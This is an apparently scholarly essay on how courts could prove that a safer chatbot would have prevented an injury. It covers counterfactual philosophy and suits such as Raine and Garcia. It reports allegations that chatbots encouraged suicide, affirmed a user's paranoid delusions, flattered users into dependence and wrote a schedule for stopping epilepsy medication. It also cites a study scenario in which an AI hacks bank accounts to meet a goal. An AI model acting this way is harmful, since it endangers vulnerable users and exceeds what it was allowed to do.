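A filter is a separate program that checks the model's replies and blocks dangerous ones. Adding one doesn't change the model's weights or random draws, so the model would have written the same reply, and an expert only has to run the filter on the recorded text. If the filter blocks that text and displays a standard emergency message instead, the user would not have read the advice to wait. The answer is less definite if the service has the model try again after each blocked reply. If the filter catches half of all bad replies and never blocks a good one, each new attempt has a 30% chance of showing the user bad advice, a 40% chance of showing good advice,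 and a 30% chance of another block. The user would end up with bad advice 43% of the time (30/70).

A hard stop is a rule that ends the conversation at a warning sign, such as a mention of chest pain. If the sign is in the user's own message, a reader can tell from the transcript whether the rule would have applied, and the conversation before that point stays the same. What happens next depends on the user, who might call a doctor or open a rival company's chatbot.

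Because an earlier or later version of the product exists, engineers can test it, and the developer can hardly call it impossible to build. But two versions differ in many ways, and the choice between versions can decide the case. It would for someone injured while using OpenAI's May 2026 model, since the lower bound is 78% against the June model but 33% against the August one.

A model retrained without the flaw usually does not exist, so somebody would have to make it. That raises problems of its own.

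Finally, the court could ask what the user would have done without a chatbot. If 10% of such people would have stayed at home anyway, the lower bound is 83%. If 50% would have, it is 17%, which is worse for the claimant than the lower bound from a comparison with the 40% model.

| Fix | What the expert examines | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on the same weights | The recorded reply | What the user would have seen instead |
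| Conversation ended at a warning sign | The transcript | What the user would have done next |
| Earlier or later version | Both versions, by replay or repeated runs | Which of their differences the developer owed |
| Retrained model | Several new models | Which of them the developer would have released |
| No chatbot | Evidence about the user and similar people | Everything the user would have done |

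### How courts choose the comparison

In *If*, a study of how lawyers use "what if" questions, Strassfeld (1992) argues that jurors should ask what would have happened if the defendant had done what the law required. For example, they should ask whether a driver would still have hit the claimant at a reasonable speed. Robert Cole wanted courts to ask more broadly what the defendant would have done instead. Strassfeld rejects this because the purpose is to isolate the effect of the wrongful part of the conduct. On his view, a developer can't defend itself by showing that it would otherwise have released a worse model.

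When a person lacked a licence for what they were doing, courts should ask what would have happened if the person had held one. Some courts have mistakenly asked what would have happened if the person had not engaged in the activity at all. A skilled but unlicensed driver might have had the same accident with a licence. Comparing an unsafe chatbot with no chatbot is the same mistake if the developer's only fault was to omit a safeguard. The comparison is correct only if the law required the developer to keep the product off the market.

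Strassfeld also considers how much else has to change. A driver who obeyed the speed limit might have been a more careful person in general, and so more attentive. Jurors should ignore that possibility, because the law required only a lower speed. But they should count the extra time the driver would have had to notice a child running into the road. For a chatbot, jurors should likewise ignore the possibility that a company willing to install an emergency detector would probably have trained its model better too. But if the detector's alerts would have revealed a pattern of bad advice weeks before the injury, jurors should count that earlier discovery, because it is an effect of the fix.

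On Robertson's approach, the court corrects the defendant's conduct only as far as necessary to make it non-negligent. This favours the developer when more than one fix would have been adequate. Suppose a weak filter would have reduced bad replies from 60% to 40%, and a strict one to 10%. The lower bounds are 33% and 83%, so causation is easier to prove with the strict filter. But the developer will say that the weak filter would have satisfied its duty, and the claimant would then have to persuade the court that a company using it would still have been careless. The claimant needs a fix that brings bad replies below 30% to get a lower bound above 50%, and the more ambitious the fix, the harder it is to prove that omitting it was a breach.

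In product liability, the claimant may have to name the fixed model from the start. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the Restatement's 1998 volume on products requires a claimant alleging a defective design to identify a reasonable alternative design, one that keeps the product's benefits while reducing its risks. A chatbot that refuses to discuss health would probably not qualify if medical information was one of those benefits. Sharkey notes that courts have not widely adopted this demanding rule. Most use some form of risk-utility test, in which jurors weigh a design's benefits against its risks. Under that test, jurors could find a design defective without having a detailed alternative in mind, but they would still need one to decide whether the defect caused the injury.

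A court would probably treat the claim as one about design, even if the claimant called the bad reply a manufacturing defect to avoid the problem. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own blueprint, such as the hairline crack that makes a Coca-Cola bottle explode in Sharkey's example. The sampler worked as its designers intended when it drew the bad reply, and the 4% or 60% failure rate is part of the blueprint. If the reply did count as a manufacturing defect, the court would compare it with a good reply, just as it would naturally compare the cracked bottle with an intact one, and the sampler would no longer matter.

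In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) define harm relative to a default action or policy, which the user of the definition has to specify. An action harms someone to the extent that the person would have been better off under the default. The default might be a placebo when the action is giving a medicine, and they suggest the standard clinical policy for a negligent medical decision.

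Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover by themselves. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived without it. Treatment 2 kills 10% of patients who would have lived without it, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered untreated. If the baseline is treatment 1 instead of no treatment, that figure rises to 16%, even though treatment 2 kills the same patients, because 80% of them would have survived with treatment 1. This assumes that treatment 1's successes are unrelated to treatment 2's deaths.

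This agrees with Strassfeld's approach if the court bases its default on the defendant's duty. If the court used the industry's usual practice instead, omitting a safeguard would never count as a cause when every company carelessly omitted it.

### Retraining and the luck of the run

Retraining is the hardest fix to define, because a new training run changes many behaviours at once. Each weight in a neural network contributes to many replies, so training that improves medical advice can also affect the model's tone, the length of its answers and what it refuses to discuss. Ravfogel and colleagues found that even editing a single fact changed some unrelated sentences.

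Training typically starts from random weights and presents the examples in a random order, so repeating it with a different seed produces a different model. Even with the same seed, changing one example changes the weights and every later adjustment to them.

Suppose an engineer removes the flawed medical data and trains five models that differ only in their seeds. The failure rates here are invented to show what is at stake:

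| Run | Bad replies | Lower bound, against a deployed model at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 67% |
| B | 30% | 50% |
| C | 40% | 33% |
| D | 50% | 17% |
| E | 60% | 0% |

The claimant can meet the standard of proof from the rates alone only if run A counts as the fixed model. One alternative is to average the five runs, which gives a failure rate of 40% and a lower bound of 33%. Another approach is to use the run the developer would have released. A careful company that trained all five would have tested them and chosen A, but a company that could afford only one would have had to release whichever it got.

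The deployed model may have come from an unlucky training run. Suppose the original recipe produces models that fail 45% of the time on average, but the deployed one failed 60% of the time. Training again with the same recipe would then, on average, have removed 15 of the 20 percentage points that the claimant attributes to the better data. If the developer's only fault was its choice of data, arguably only the other 5 points count. If its fault was releasing the model without testing it, all 20 may count, because a test would have revealed the 60% rate in time. A developer can detect an unlucky training run this way before release, whereas nobody can inspect a single reply in advance.

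An expert who wants to separate the effect of the data from the effect of chance should therefore train several models on each recipe. For a large commercial model, that would cost far more than most lawsuits are worth, so a claimant does better to choose a narrower fix when the duty allows one, such as a filter or further training of the deployed weights. Strassfeld similarly argues that in legal hypotheticals generally, removing one element from a known story is usually easy but constructing an alternative requires more evidence, and that confidence in a long chain of events should be low even when each link is probable.

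### What would have stayed the same

Once the court has chosen a fix, it has to decide which other events to leave as they were. *Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin* (Goodsell, 2021) retells a puzzle about this by the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. Someone tosses a truly random coin, and while it is in the air you decline to bet on heads. It lands heads. It seems obvious that if you had bet, you would have won. The philosopher Michael Slote disagreed, because if you had bet, the coin might have landed differently.

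A natural defence of the obvious answer about Morgenbesser's coin is that your bet could not have influenced the toss, so there is no reason to imagine a new one. The same principle can help a court decide whether to hold a chatbot's random draws constant. If the service gives each conversation its own seed, and the seed does not depend on which model is running, the draws should stay the same, as the coin toss does. If one generator serves many users in turn, this user would have received different draws if another model had been running, so there is no reason to hold them constant. The answer therefore depends on how the service works, which an engineer can find out.

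The user's later messages change in either kind of service, because they respond to the model's replies. A but-for test that adds the missing safeguard but keeps a recorded message such as "Good, I'll lie down" would also keep an effect of the safeguard's absence.

When no single reply was enough to cause the injury, the user's other conversations are useful evidence of how they would have responded, as McWilliams's habits were in his widow's case. A simulated user can continue the conversation, but each run will go differently, so the result is a rate even if the first reply came from a replay.

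### Whether there is a fact to find

Suppose the court decides that the fixed model would have received fresh draws. Philosophers disagree about whether there is then any fact about what it would have output. Most of them start from an account that Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed. As Hájek summarises it in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true when C holds in the most similar possible worlds where A holds. This account is hard to apply to a random model, because a world where the model outputs "go" and a world where it outputs "wait" seem equally similar to ours.

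On Stalnaker's view, such a sentence is about a single world. The fixed model's reply in that world is either harmful or harmless, so either the harm would have happened or it would not have. Stalnaker accepted that there may be no fact that settles which. Some later philosophers hold that there is a specific fact. On their view, which Hájek criticises in *Contra counterfactism*, there is an exact number of heads that a coin would have shown if somebody had tossed it 1,000 times.

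Lewis allows several worlds to tie as the most similar to the actual one, and a "would" claim is true only if it holds in all of them. If the fixed model outputs "go" in some of these worlds and "wait" in others, it is false that the model would have output "go" and also false that it would have output "wait", though it might have output either.

Alan Hájek draws a more sweeping conclusion in *Most Counterfactuals are False*. A blog post about the paper, *Most Counterfactuals are False* (2007), sets out the argument. If something might not have happened, it is false that it would have happened. If there was any chance, however small, of its not happening, then it might not have happened. Nearly everything has some chance of not happening, so most claims about what would have happened are false. In the rare version of the example, the fixed model gives a good reply 99% of the time, but on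 Hájek's argument it is still false that it would have given one.

Jurors have to answer yes or no. On Stalnaker's view, they can treat the question like any other uncertain matter. If the two models' draws are unrelated, they can be 60% confident in the common version that the fixed model's reply would have been harmless, so the claimant wins. Jurors who took Lewis or Hájek literally would have to answer no in both versions. On Hájek's argument, they would also have to answer no in the speeding case, because there is always a tiny chance that the slower car would have hit the pedestrian too.

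No court could run tort law that way, but the wording of the test allows another reading. Robertson asks whether the claimant "probably would have" escaped the injury. Jurors can take this to mean that, under the fix, there would have been a better than even chance of a harmless reply. Lewis can accept this claim because the chance is the same in all of the most similar worlds. But when bad replies are rare, a useless safeguard can satisfy this reading, so the court must also require that the fix lower the risk substantially.

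The disagreement matters only when something is left to chance. If the court holds the random draws constant, the inputs determine the fixed model's reply, so all three philosophers can accept the result of the replay.

### Causal models without hidden noise

Pearl's method assumes that hidden noise determines a single outcome for every hypothetical. Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, drops that assumption by letting an equation allow several results. His example is an untreated patient who did not recover. In Pearl's models, she either certainly would have recovered with the treatment or certainly would not have, whereas Beckers's models allow both outcomes, and no fact about the actual world has to determine which would have occurred.

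Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, adds probabilities and offers the result as a compromise between Pearl and Dawid. He agrees with Dawid that scientists should not invent hidden variables to make the world deterministic, and with Pearl that questions about what would have happened still have meaning. The bad reply shows how the deployed model behaved that evening but says nothing about how the fixed model would have behaved. The fixed model therefore keeps its ordinary failure rate, and:

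probability of necessity = 1 − p0

This gives 60% in the common version and 99% in the rare one, the same as for independent draws. There are no upper and lower bounds, because there is no hidden share of occasions to discover. Beckers proves that a separate proposal by Sainyam Galhotra and Halpern gives the same results.

The formula requires a complete causal model, one that includes every factor affecting the reply other than pure chance. Suppose half of users describe the symptom vaguely and half describe it clearly:

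| | Deployed model's bad replies | Fixed model's bad replies |
|---|---|---|
| Vague description | 90% | 70% |
| Clear description | 30% | 10% |
| All users | 60% | 40% |

Three quarters of the bad replies go to users with vague descriptions. The fixed model would have given those users a good reply 30% of the time, and the others 90% of the time. The correct average is therefore 45%, not 60%, and it falls below the standard of proof. An expert can avoid this error by testing the fixed model on the claimant's actual words, which gives 30% for a vague description and 90% for a clear one.

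In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) applies his approach to chatbots and criticises the replay methods of Chatzi, Ravfogel and their colleagues. He distinguishes a literal interpretation of a model, which includes its random number generator, from an idealised one, in which each token is truly random. He prefers the idealised interpretation because it is what the designers intend. On that interpretation, anyone can find out how a model would have responded to a different prompt by running it on that prompt. He proves this, but leaves changes to the model itself for later work.

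A court is trying to establish what happened to one person. Designers' intentions are a good guide to what a language model is for, but jurors seem to have little reason to ignore the random number generator's state if the service recorded it.

The formula also gives strange results when a fix is nearly worthless. Suppose a safeguard reduces bad replies from 4% to 3.9%. Beckers's formula gives a probability of necessity of 96.1%, whereas shared draws and a stable sampler give 2.5%. If the safeguard had no effect on the reply at all, his method would leave the actual reply in place and give a probability of zero, so a tiny improvement moves the answer from 0% to 96%. A court using the formula would therefore again need to require that the fix lower the risk substantially.

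| View, with fresh draws | Is there a fact about the fixed model's reply? | Would the reply have been harmless, in the common version? |
|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker | One answer is true, though perhaps nothing settles which | Jurors can be 60% confident that it would |
| Lewis | No, it might have been either | No, but there would have been a 60% chance of it |
| Hájek | No, and the same goes for most hypotheticals | No, and not in the rare version either |
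| Beckers | No, several replies were possible | The probability is 60% |

### Stating the whole claim

The claim that a fixed model would not have caused the harm is well defined once it specifies the change to the model, what is held constant, and the harm. It then has a definite answer or a definite probability, even if nobody has the evidence to work it out. The parties can argue separately about whether the law required that change and whether the court should hold those things constant.

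Whether an injury was avoidable can depend on how it is described. In *Dillon v. Twin States Gas & Electric* (1932), a New Hampshire case that Strassfeld discusses, a boy fell from a bridge, touched wires that a company had negligently left charged, and died. The fall might have killed or crippled him anyway. The court sent the case back for findings on what the fall would have done, because the answer affected what the company owed. A chatbot user who claims that a safeguard would have prevented "the injury" should likewise specify whether they mean an injury that night, an injury from this reply, or any injury from the illness.

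Three invented pleadings show how the test works. In one, the claimant's lawyer writes, "If the developer had tested its model responsibly, my client would be healthy today." This does not name a change to the model, since testing alone does not alter a reply. Testing could have led to a filter, a retrained model or a cancelled release. The sentence also doesn't specify whether the draws and the user's messages stay the same, and "healthy today" covers the illness as well as the delay in treating it. The lawyer would have to rewrite the claim before any experiment could test it.

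Another lawyer writes, "If the developer had switched on its existing emergency filter, and the user's message and the random draws had been the same, the user would not have seen the 9:14 p.m. reply advising them to wait." An expert can get a yes-or-no answer by running the filter on the recorded reply. The expert doesn't need the generator's state, because the model would have written the same text. The lawyer still has to prove that the user would have gone to hospital if the reply had been blocked, but that question doesn't involve the sampler.

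A third pleading concerns a long conversation: "If the developer had retrained its model without the flawed medical data, the model would probably not have advised the user to stay at home at any time in those three months." The harm is reasonably clear, but the pleading does not specify a training run or the user's later messages. The lawyer could add that the comparison starts from the user's first message, uses fresh draws and a simulated user, and averages over several training runs. The claim would then have a definite probability but no yes-or-no answer. If the deployed model gave the advice in 90% of the simulated conversations and the retrained models gave it in 30%, the lower bound on the probability of causation would be 67%. The developer could still object that the simulated user was nothing like the real one.

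## What the first chatbot cases argue about cause

Lawyers in the first chatbot lawsuits have rarely stated their causal claims this precisely. That is normal early in a case, because a complaint only has to allege facts that would justify a verdict if proved. No court in the suits below has yet decided whether a chatbot caused an injury.

The two sides can argue about cause in several ways. A counterfactual argument is about whether this injury would have happened if something had been different. A rate argument is about how often the product leads to injuries of this kind. A contribution argument is that the product was one of several things that together produced the injury, and a side can make it without establishing what would have happened if the product had been absent.

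| Case | Claimant's argument | Company's argument | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | Contribution | Free speech, at the first stage | Most claims survived in May 2025; settled in January 2026 |
| *Raine* | Counterfactual and contribution | Counterfactual and contribution | Coordinated with other California suits in February 2026 |
| Soelberg suits | Counterfactual | Overlap between the two suits | Federal suit allowed to proceed in April 2026 |
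| Florida State University | Contribution | No knowledge of the plan, no duty to warn | Motion to dismiss in September 2026 |
| Epilepsy | Counterfactual, by implication | – | Filed in October 2026 |

Neither side relies mainly on a rate in any of these suits, although OpenAI has published failure rates that could help either side.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, Google and the founders of Character.AI over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app on which users talk to artificial characters. According to Tech Justice Law, one of the organisations behind her suit, Garcia argued that the defendants had recklessly designed a product that imitates people and had marketed it to children. She alleged that the app's characters had manipulated Sewell for months and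 that his death was the predictable result of the defendants' conduct.

Predictability matters more for legal cause than for factual cause. Even if a dangerous product predictably leads to deaths, a particular death might have happened without it. To satisfy the but-for test, Garcia would have needed an alternative to compare with what happened, and her allegations suggest two. If the company had kept children off the app, Sewell would have received no replies from it, so a court would not have to ask what a different model would have written. If the company had made its characters less human, they would still have replied to him, so a court would have had to compare the two products.

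On 21 May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the suit continue, including the wrongful death claim, as Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports. The judge rejected the company's threshold free-speech argument and dismissed only a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true. The judge therefore let Garcia try to prove causation but did not decide whether she could.

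She argued that Google contributed to the harm. The judge wrote that Google's alleged involvement supported the theory that it had "substantially participated" in integrating its models into the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Google had also given Character Technologies access to its cloud computers. Under the but-for test, Google could answer that Character Technologies would have rented computers from someone else. The NESS test counts only actual conditions, so it would disregard this hypothetical supplier, and Google's help could still be a cause.

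No jury will consider these arguments, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). After the 2025 order, Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins of this kind might give claimants "false hope". He also thought such suits might overwhelm the AI industry. The settlement is poor evidence for either prediction, since companies settle for many reasons besides the strength of a causal claim.

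### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine's parents make two main allegations against OpenAI in their *First Amended Complaint*. The first is that the company squeezed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to launch the model a day before Google presented a rival. The second is that OpenAI's systems detected Adam's crisis as it developed but never stopped a conversation.

To connect the missing tests to Adam's death, the Raines would first have to show that testing would have led to a safeguard. Their allegation about the conversations is simpler because they say OpenAI already had a safeguard. ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted books and, they say, stops the conversation. OpenAI could have treated conversations about self-harm the same way. The Raines add that a reasonable system would also have alerted the authorities and suggested that Adam seek help.

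The Raines' main alternative is thus a hard stop, which an expert could apply to the recorded conversation. According to the Raines, OpenAI's moderation system, a separate program that scores messages for dangerous content, flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. A rule that ended the conversation whenever confidence passed 90% would have taken effect at least once and perhaps many times, depending on what Adam did after each stop.

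The Raines' case also illustrates the difference between a rate and a replay. The Raines cite OpenAI documentation that puts the moderation system's accuracy in detecting self-harm content at up to 99.8%. But the system scored the last image Adam uploaded, on the day he died, at 0%, so a filter that judged each message separately would have let it through. The accuracy rate, taken at face value, suggests that a filter would almost certainly have caught it. They therefore need a rule that would have operated earlier, or one that considers the whole conversation, which they say OpenAI's technology could already do.

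The Raines also argue that ChatGPT's replies, which tended to prolong the conversation, "were not random responses" but the result of design choices. A sampler did draw every token at random, but the design determined the probabilities. The Raines count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, six times as many as by Adam. A pattern across hundreds of replies is evidence of a tendency, even though any single bad reply might be an unlucky draw. But it is harder to say which of those replies made the difference, so the more the Raines rely on the pattern, the more their argument becomes one about contribution.

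OpenAI answered in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes its statement that the full chat history shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". The company relies on Adam's own account of significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, in the years before he first used the chatbot. It also says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context.

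Adam's earlier risk factors support the argument that he might have died without ChatGPT. The strength of that argument depends on how a chatbot's effect combines with a user's existing risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a missing safeguard adds half a percentage point to every user's risk of death. If a user's risk would otherwise have been 1%, the total is 1.5%, and the lower bound on the probability of causation is 33%. If it would otherwise have been 0.01%, the lower bound is 98%. If the missing safeguard instead triples every user's risk, the lower bound is 67% for both users, and a troubled history does not reduce it. Chatbots may well affect vulnerable people more than others, so OpenAI would need evidence about how the risks combine as well as about Adam's past.

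The hundred referrals are strong evidence that a fix producing only more referrals would have failed. Adam had not followed the ones he received, and a court could treat him like McWilliams, who probably would not have worn a safety belt if given one. The referrals are much weaker evidence against a hard stop, which would have worked whether or not he followed advice. They are also weak evidence of how well ChatGPT usually responded. If both sides' counts are right, it mentioned suicide up to 13 times for every referral, although the two sides may have counted different things.

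The timing of the referrals also matters, because referrals early in a conversation would not show that the model still responded well hours later. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that some safeguards might not work in longer conversations (Los Angeles Times, 2025). At the peak, Adam and ChatGPT exchanged more than 650 messages a day, according to his parents. A test with short conversations could therefore make the model look safer than it was when Adam used it.

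OpenAI also attributes the harm at least partly to Adam's "failure to heed warnings" and to other people's failure to respond to obvious signs of distress, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The company says he tried to get around ChatGPT's guardrails. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else". Even if OpenAI is right about the others, that would not rule out ChatGPT as a cause, because one death can have many but-for causes. The argument matters mainly for damages, which a court can reduce when the injured person or someone else was also at fault.

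### The coordinated California suits

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court grouped *Raine* with eleven other suits as JCCP 5431 so that one judge can manage them together (*Order re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. By July there were about two dozen suits. Claimants' lawyers expected 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026).

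The families who asked for coordination all allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to make people psychologically dependent on it, through a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, flattery, prompts to keep talking and constant availability. Some of these features could be fixed in ways whose effects depend little on random sampling. For example, if the developer should have limited the hours a person can spend with the chatbot, an expert can apply that limit to the log. Removing the flattery would require a different model, so experts would again have to compare replies.

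The families also pointed out that their suits involve the same version of the same product. Experts could therefore measure once how much a given change to GPT-4o reduces dangerous replies, and every claimant could use the result. Each family would still have to connect that result to one person's conversations. The families described ChatGPT's harmful outputs as "unpredictable", which is compatible with the Raines' claim that the responses were not random, because a design can make dangerous replies common even if nobody can predict a single reply.

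*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four more suits for individuals on 14 October 2026 and expect them to join the proceeding. One concerns the suicide of Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old from Lebanon. Tech Justice Law (2026) stresses that he had no history of mental health problems and that the police found no family or emotional cause for his death. His lawyers have thus prepared for the defence that OpenAI used in *Raine*.

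Ruling out other causes makes it more likely that Mathias would have lived if he had never used ChatGPT, but it does not show what a ChatGPT with better safeguards would have done. His lawyers describe philosophical conversations in which the chatbot convinced him that life was suffering. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek idea of a good life, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. A filter for explicit talk of self-harm might have blocked little of this. His father also objects to ChatGPT engaging with children at all. An effective ban on users under 18 would be an easier alternative to reason about, because the chatbot would have written nothing to Mathias.

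Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day. The suits mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix. States can usually obtain penalties for deceiving consumers without proving what would have happened to any one of them otherwise, so these suits may largely avoid the problem of individual causation.

The California families have no such shortcut. In early 2026, Mondaq noted that the court in *Raine* had not resolved duty, defect or causation. The San Francisco litigation was still under way when KQED reported on it on 1 December.

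### The Soelberg suits

After months of conversation with ChatGPT, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut, and then himself. Adams's executor, First County Bank, sued OpenAI in California state court, and Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued it in federal court there. Both say that ChatGPT encouraged his paranoid delusions. Lyons also says that OpenAI knew the risks to mentally ill users and rushed or ignored its own safety procedures before releasing GPT-4o.

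Lyons makes the most explicit but-for claim in any of these suits. In her complaint, quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, she writes that the deaths "would not have occurred but for" Soelberg's "relationship" with ChatGPT. To test that claim, a court would imagine Soelberg having no relationship with ChatGPT at all. But if OpenAI's fault was to release the model without adequate safeguards, the court should instead imagine him using a safer model. Even a model that agreed with Soelberg much less often might have confirmed some of his suspicions over hundreds of hours.

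She also writes that he was "more than ready to believe" in the delusional world that ChatGPT created. OpenAI could cite this as an admission that he would have become deluded without the chatbot. Lyons could answer that his readiness made an agreeable chatbot especially dangerous to him, and that his illness and the model's replies were both necessary for what happened.

In March 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's suit because of the similar one in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April, citing "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve every issue in the federal one (Daily Journal, 2026). He did not decide whether Lyons's claims are true.

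One of the judge's reasons bears on causation. He wrote that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. The two deaths may therefore need different counterfactuals, even though both followed the same conversations. A safeguard that kept ChatGPT from confirming Soelberg's suspicions about Adams, his mother, might have saved both of them, while one that only recognised suicidal language might have saved Soelberg but not Adams.

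### A shooting and a medication schedule

In a federal suit in Florida, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give anyone a warning that might have stopped the attack.

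The allegation that the chatbot encouraged the gunman is an argument about contribution, and it leaves open whether he would have gone ahead anyway. OpenAI's answer is mostly about duty and foresight. If a court recognised a duty to warn, it would also have to decide whether a warning would have prevented the shooting, which has little to do with language models. A warning would have worked only if it reached somebody who believed it and could act in time. The evidence would therefore be about the police or the university, including how they had treated similar warnings.

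The suit most like the example of the user with the dangerous symptom came in October 2026. The parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy, who died earlier that year, allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that prevented her seizures. They say the medicine was keeping her alive. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they also accuse ChatGPT of practising medicine without a licence, as Scott Winters does in his suit over delayed care.

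The parents' accusation implies that ChatGPT should have refused to write the schedule. An engineer could use repeated runs or a replay to test whether a fixed model would have refused, but several medical questions would remain. She might have reduced the medicine without a schedule, perhaps more abruptly, or had a fatal seizure while taking the full dose. But nobody claims that she meant to die, so the parents do not also have to account for a deliberate act between the reply and the death.

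### When a person decides between the reply and the harm

In most of the other suits, a person chose to do the final harmful act. Ayanian expects causation in such claims to be "highly fact-dependent", and the most important fact is whether the person would have acted anyway. Even a perfect replay can go no further than the chatbot's reply, because nobody can rerun the user's decision.

The rare version of the example, with failure rates of 4% and 1%, shows how much this matters. Suppose that users no longer always follow the advice, and that 30% of them do the harmful thing after a bad reply and 10% do it after a good one.

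| Among 1,000 users | Deployed model | Fixed model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed after a bad reply | 12 | 3 |
| Harmed after a good reply | 96 | 99 |
| Total | 108 | 102 |

The fix prevents 6 of the 108 injuries, so the overall rates give a lower bound of under 6% on the probability of causation. That figure is wrong for the 12 claimants who can show from the transcript that the reply was bad. If the two models' outcomes move together, and nobody acts because of a good reply, the fix would have given 9 of the 12 a good reply and prevented 6 of their injuries. Their probability of causation is therefore 50%, compared with 75% when users simply followed the advice.

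At exactly 50%, the claimant still loses. In the common version, the same calculation lowers the probability from 33% to 22%. The user's decision acts like a second random draw, which doesn't appear in any generator's log. The families therefore need other evidence, such as what the person told friends, how they had responded to earlier advice, and whether they changed course after particular replies.

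Even if a family proves that the person would not otherwise have acted, the company can still contest legal cause by arguing that the act was a superseding cause, a later event that ends the legal responsibility of whoever was careless before it. Under *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California Court of Appeal decision, someone who carelessly injures a person is liable for that person's later suicide only if the injury left the victim unable to understand the act or resist the impulse. If the defendant meant to cause serious distress, it is enough that the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. This difference may be one reason the lawyers in the October suits allege deliberate encouragement of suicide as well as negligence.

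Judges have also considered the purpose of the duty. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (1999), English police officers failed to protect a prisoner they knew to be a suicide risk. The House of Lords held that his suicide did not break the chain of causation, because the duty existed to prevent it, but halved the damages because he shared responsibility. By the same reasoning, a developer that owes its users a safeguard against self-harm could hardly argue that an act of self-harm frees it from liability, and would do better to dispute that it owed the duty.

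Crimes against other people raise a similar question about foresight. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a California radio station offered money to the first listener to find a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced another driver off the road, killing him. The state's Supreme Court held the station liable because its contest had made reckless driving foreseeable. A chatbot company can argue that a conversation is much less likely to lead to murder than a race is to lead to speeding. The claimant will point to what the particular user wrote. OpenAI's claim that it could not have known the Florida gunman's plan is therefore central to its defence, and the chat log is the best evidence for or against that claim.

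In a social media case in March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable to a young woman, known in court as K.G.M., who said that their apps had damaged her mental health. Jurors had to decide whether each company's negligence was a substantial factor in causing her harm, and they could answer yes even if they thought that her family life had also harmed her. This wording encourages lawyers to argue about whether the negligence contributed to the harm. The substantial-factor test officially includes the but-for test, but the question itself does not require jurors to imagine what would have happened with a better-designed app.

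### Two experiments on how people assign cause and blame

Researchers have begun to study how ordinary people, who make up juries, think about cause when AI is involved. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies with British and American participants. In the first, 50 people read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking into bank accounts. Participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 out of 100 and the user's at 42. They rated the likelihood of the theft at 16 without the AI and 38 without the user.

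The answers changed in the next study, where the user told the AI to hack the accounts. Participants rated the user's causal role at 82 and the AI's at 62, but their estimates of what would have happened without each were almost the same, at 24 and 22. They considered the user more of a cause without thinking that the theft depended more on the user. Jurors asked what "caused" a death may likewise give an answer that differs from their view of what would have happened otherwise, which is a good reason for a judge to ask them the but-for question separately.

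In the chatbot suits, an AI system produces words and a person acts on them. Carro and Lagnado's third study is the closest to this, because it reversed the earlier roles and had the AI instruct a person. When the AI told the person to make money and the person chose to do it by hacking, participants rated the person's causal role above 90 and the AI's below 30. When the AI specifically told the person to hack the accounts, its rating was about 56. If people judge chatbots in the same way, families whose transcripts contain specific instructions will persuade a jury more easily than those who can show only general encouragement.

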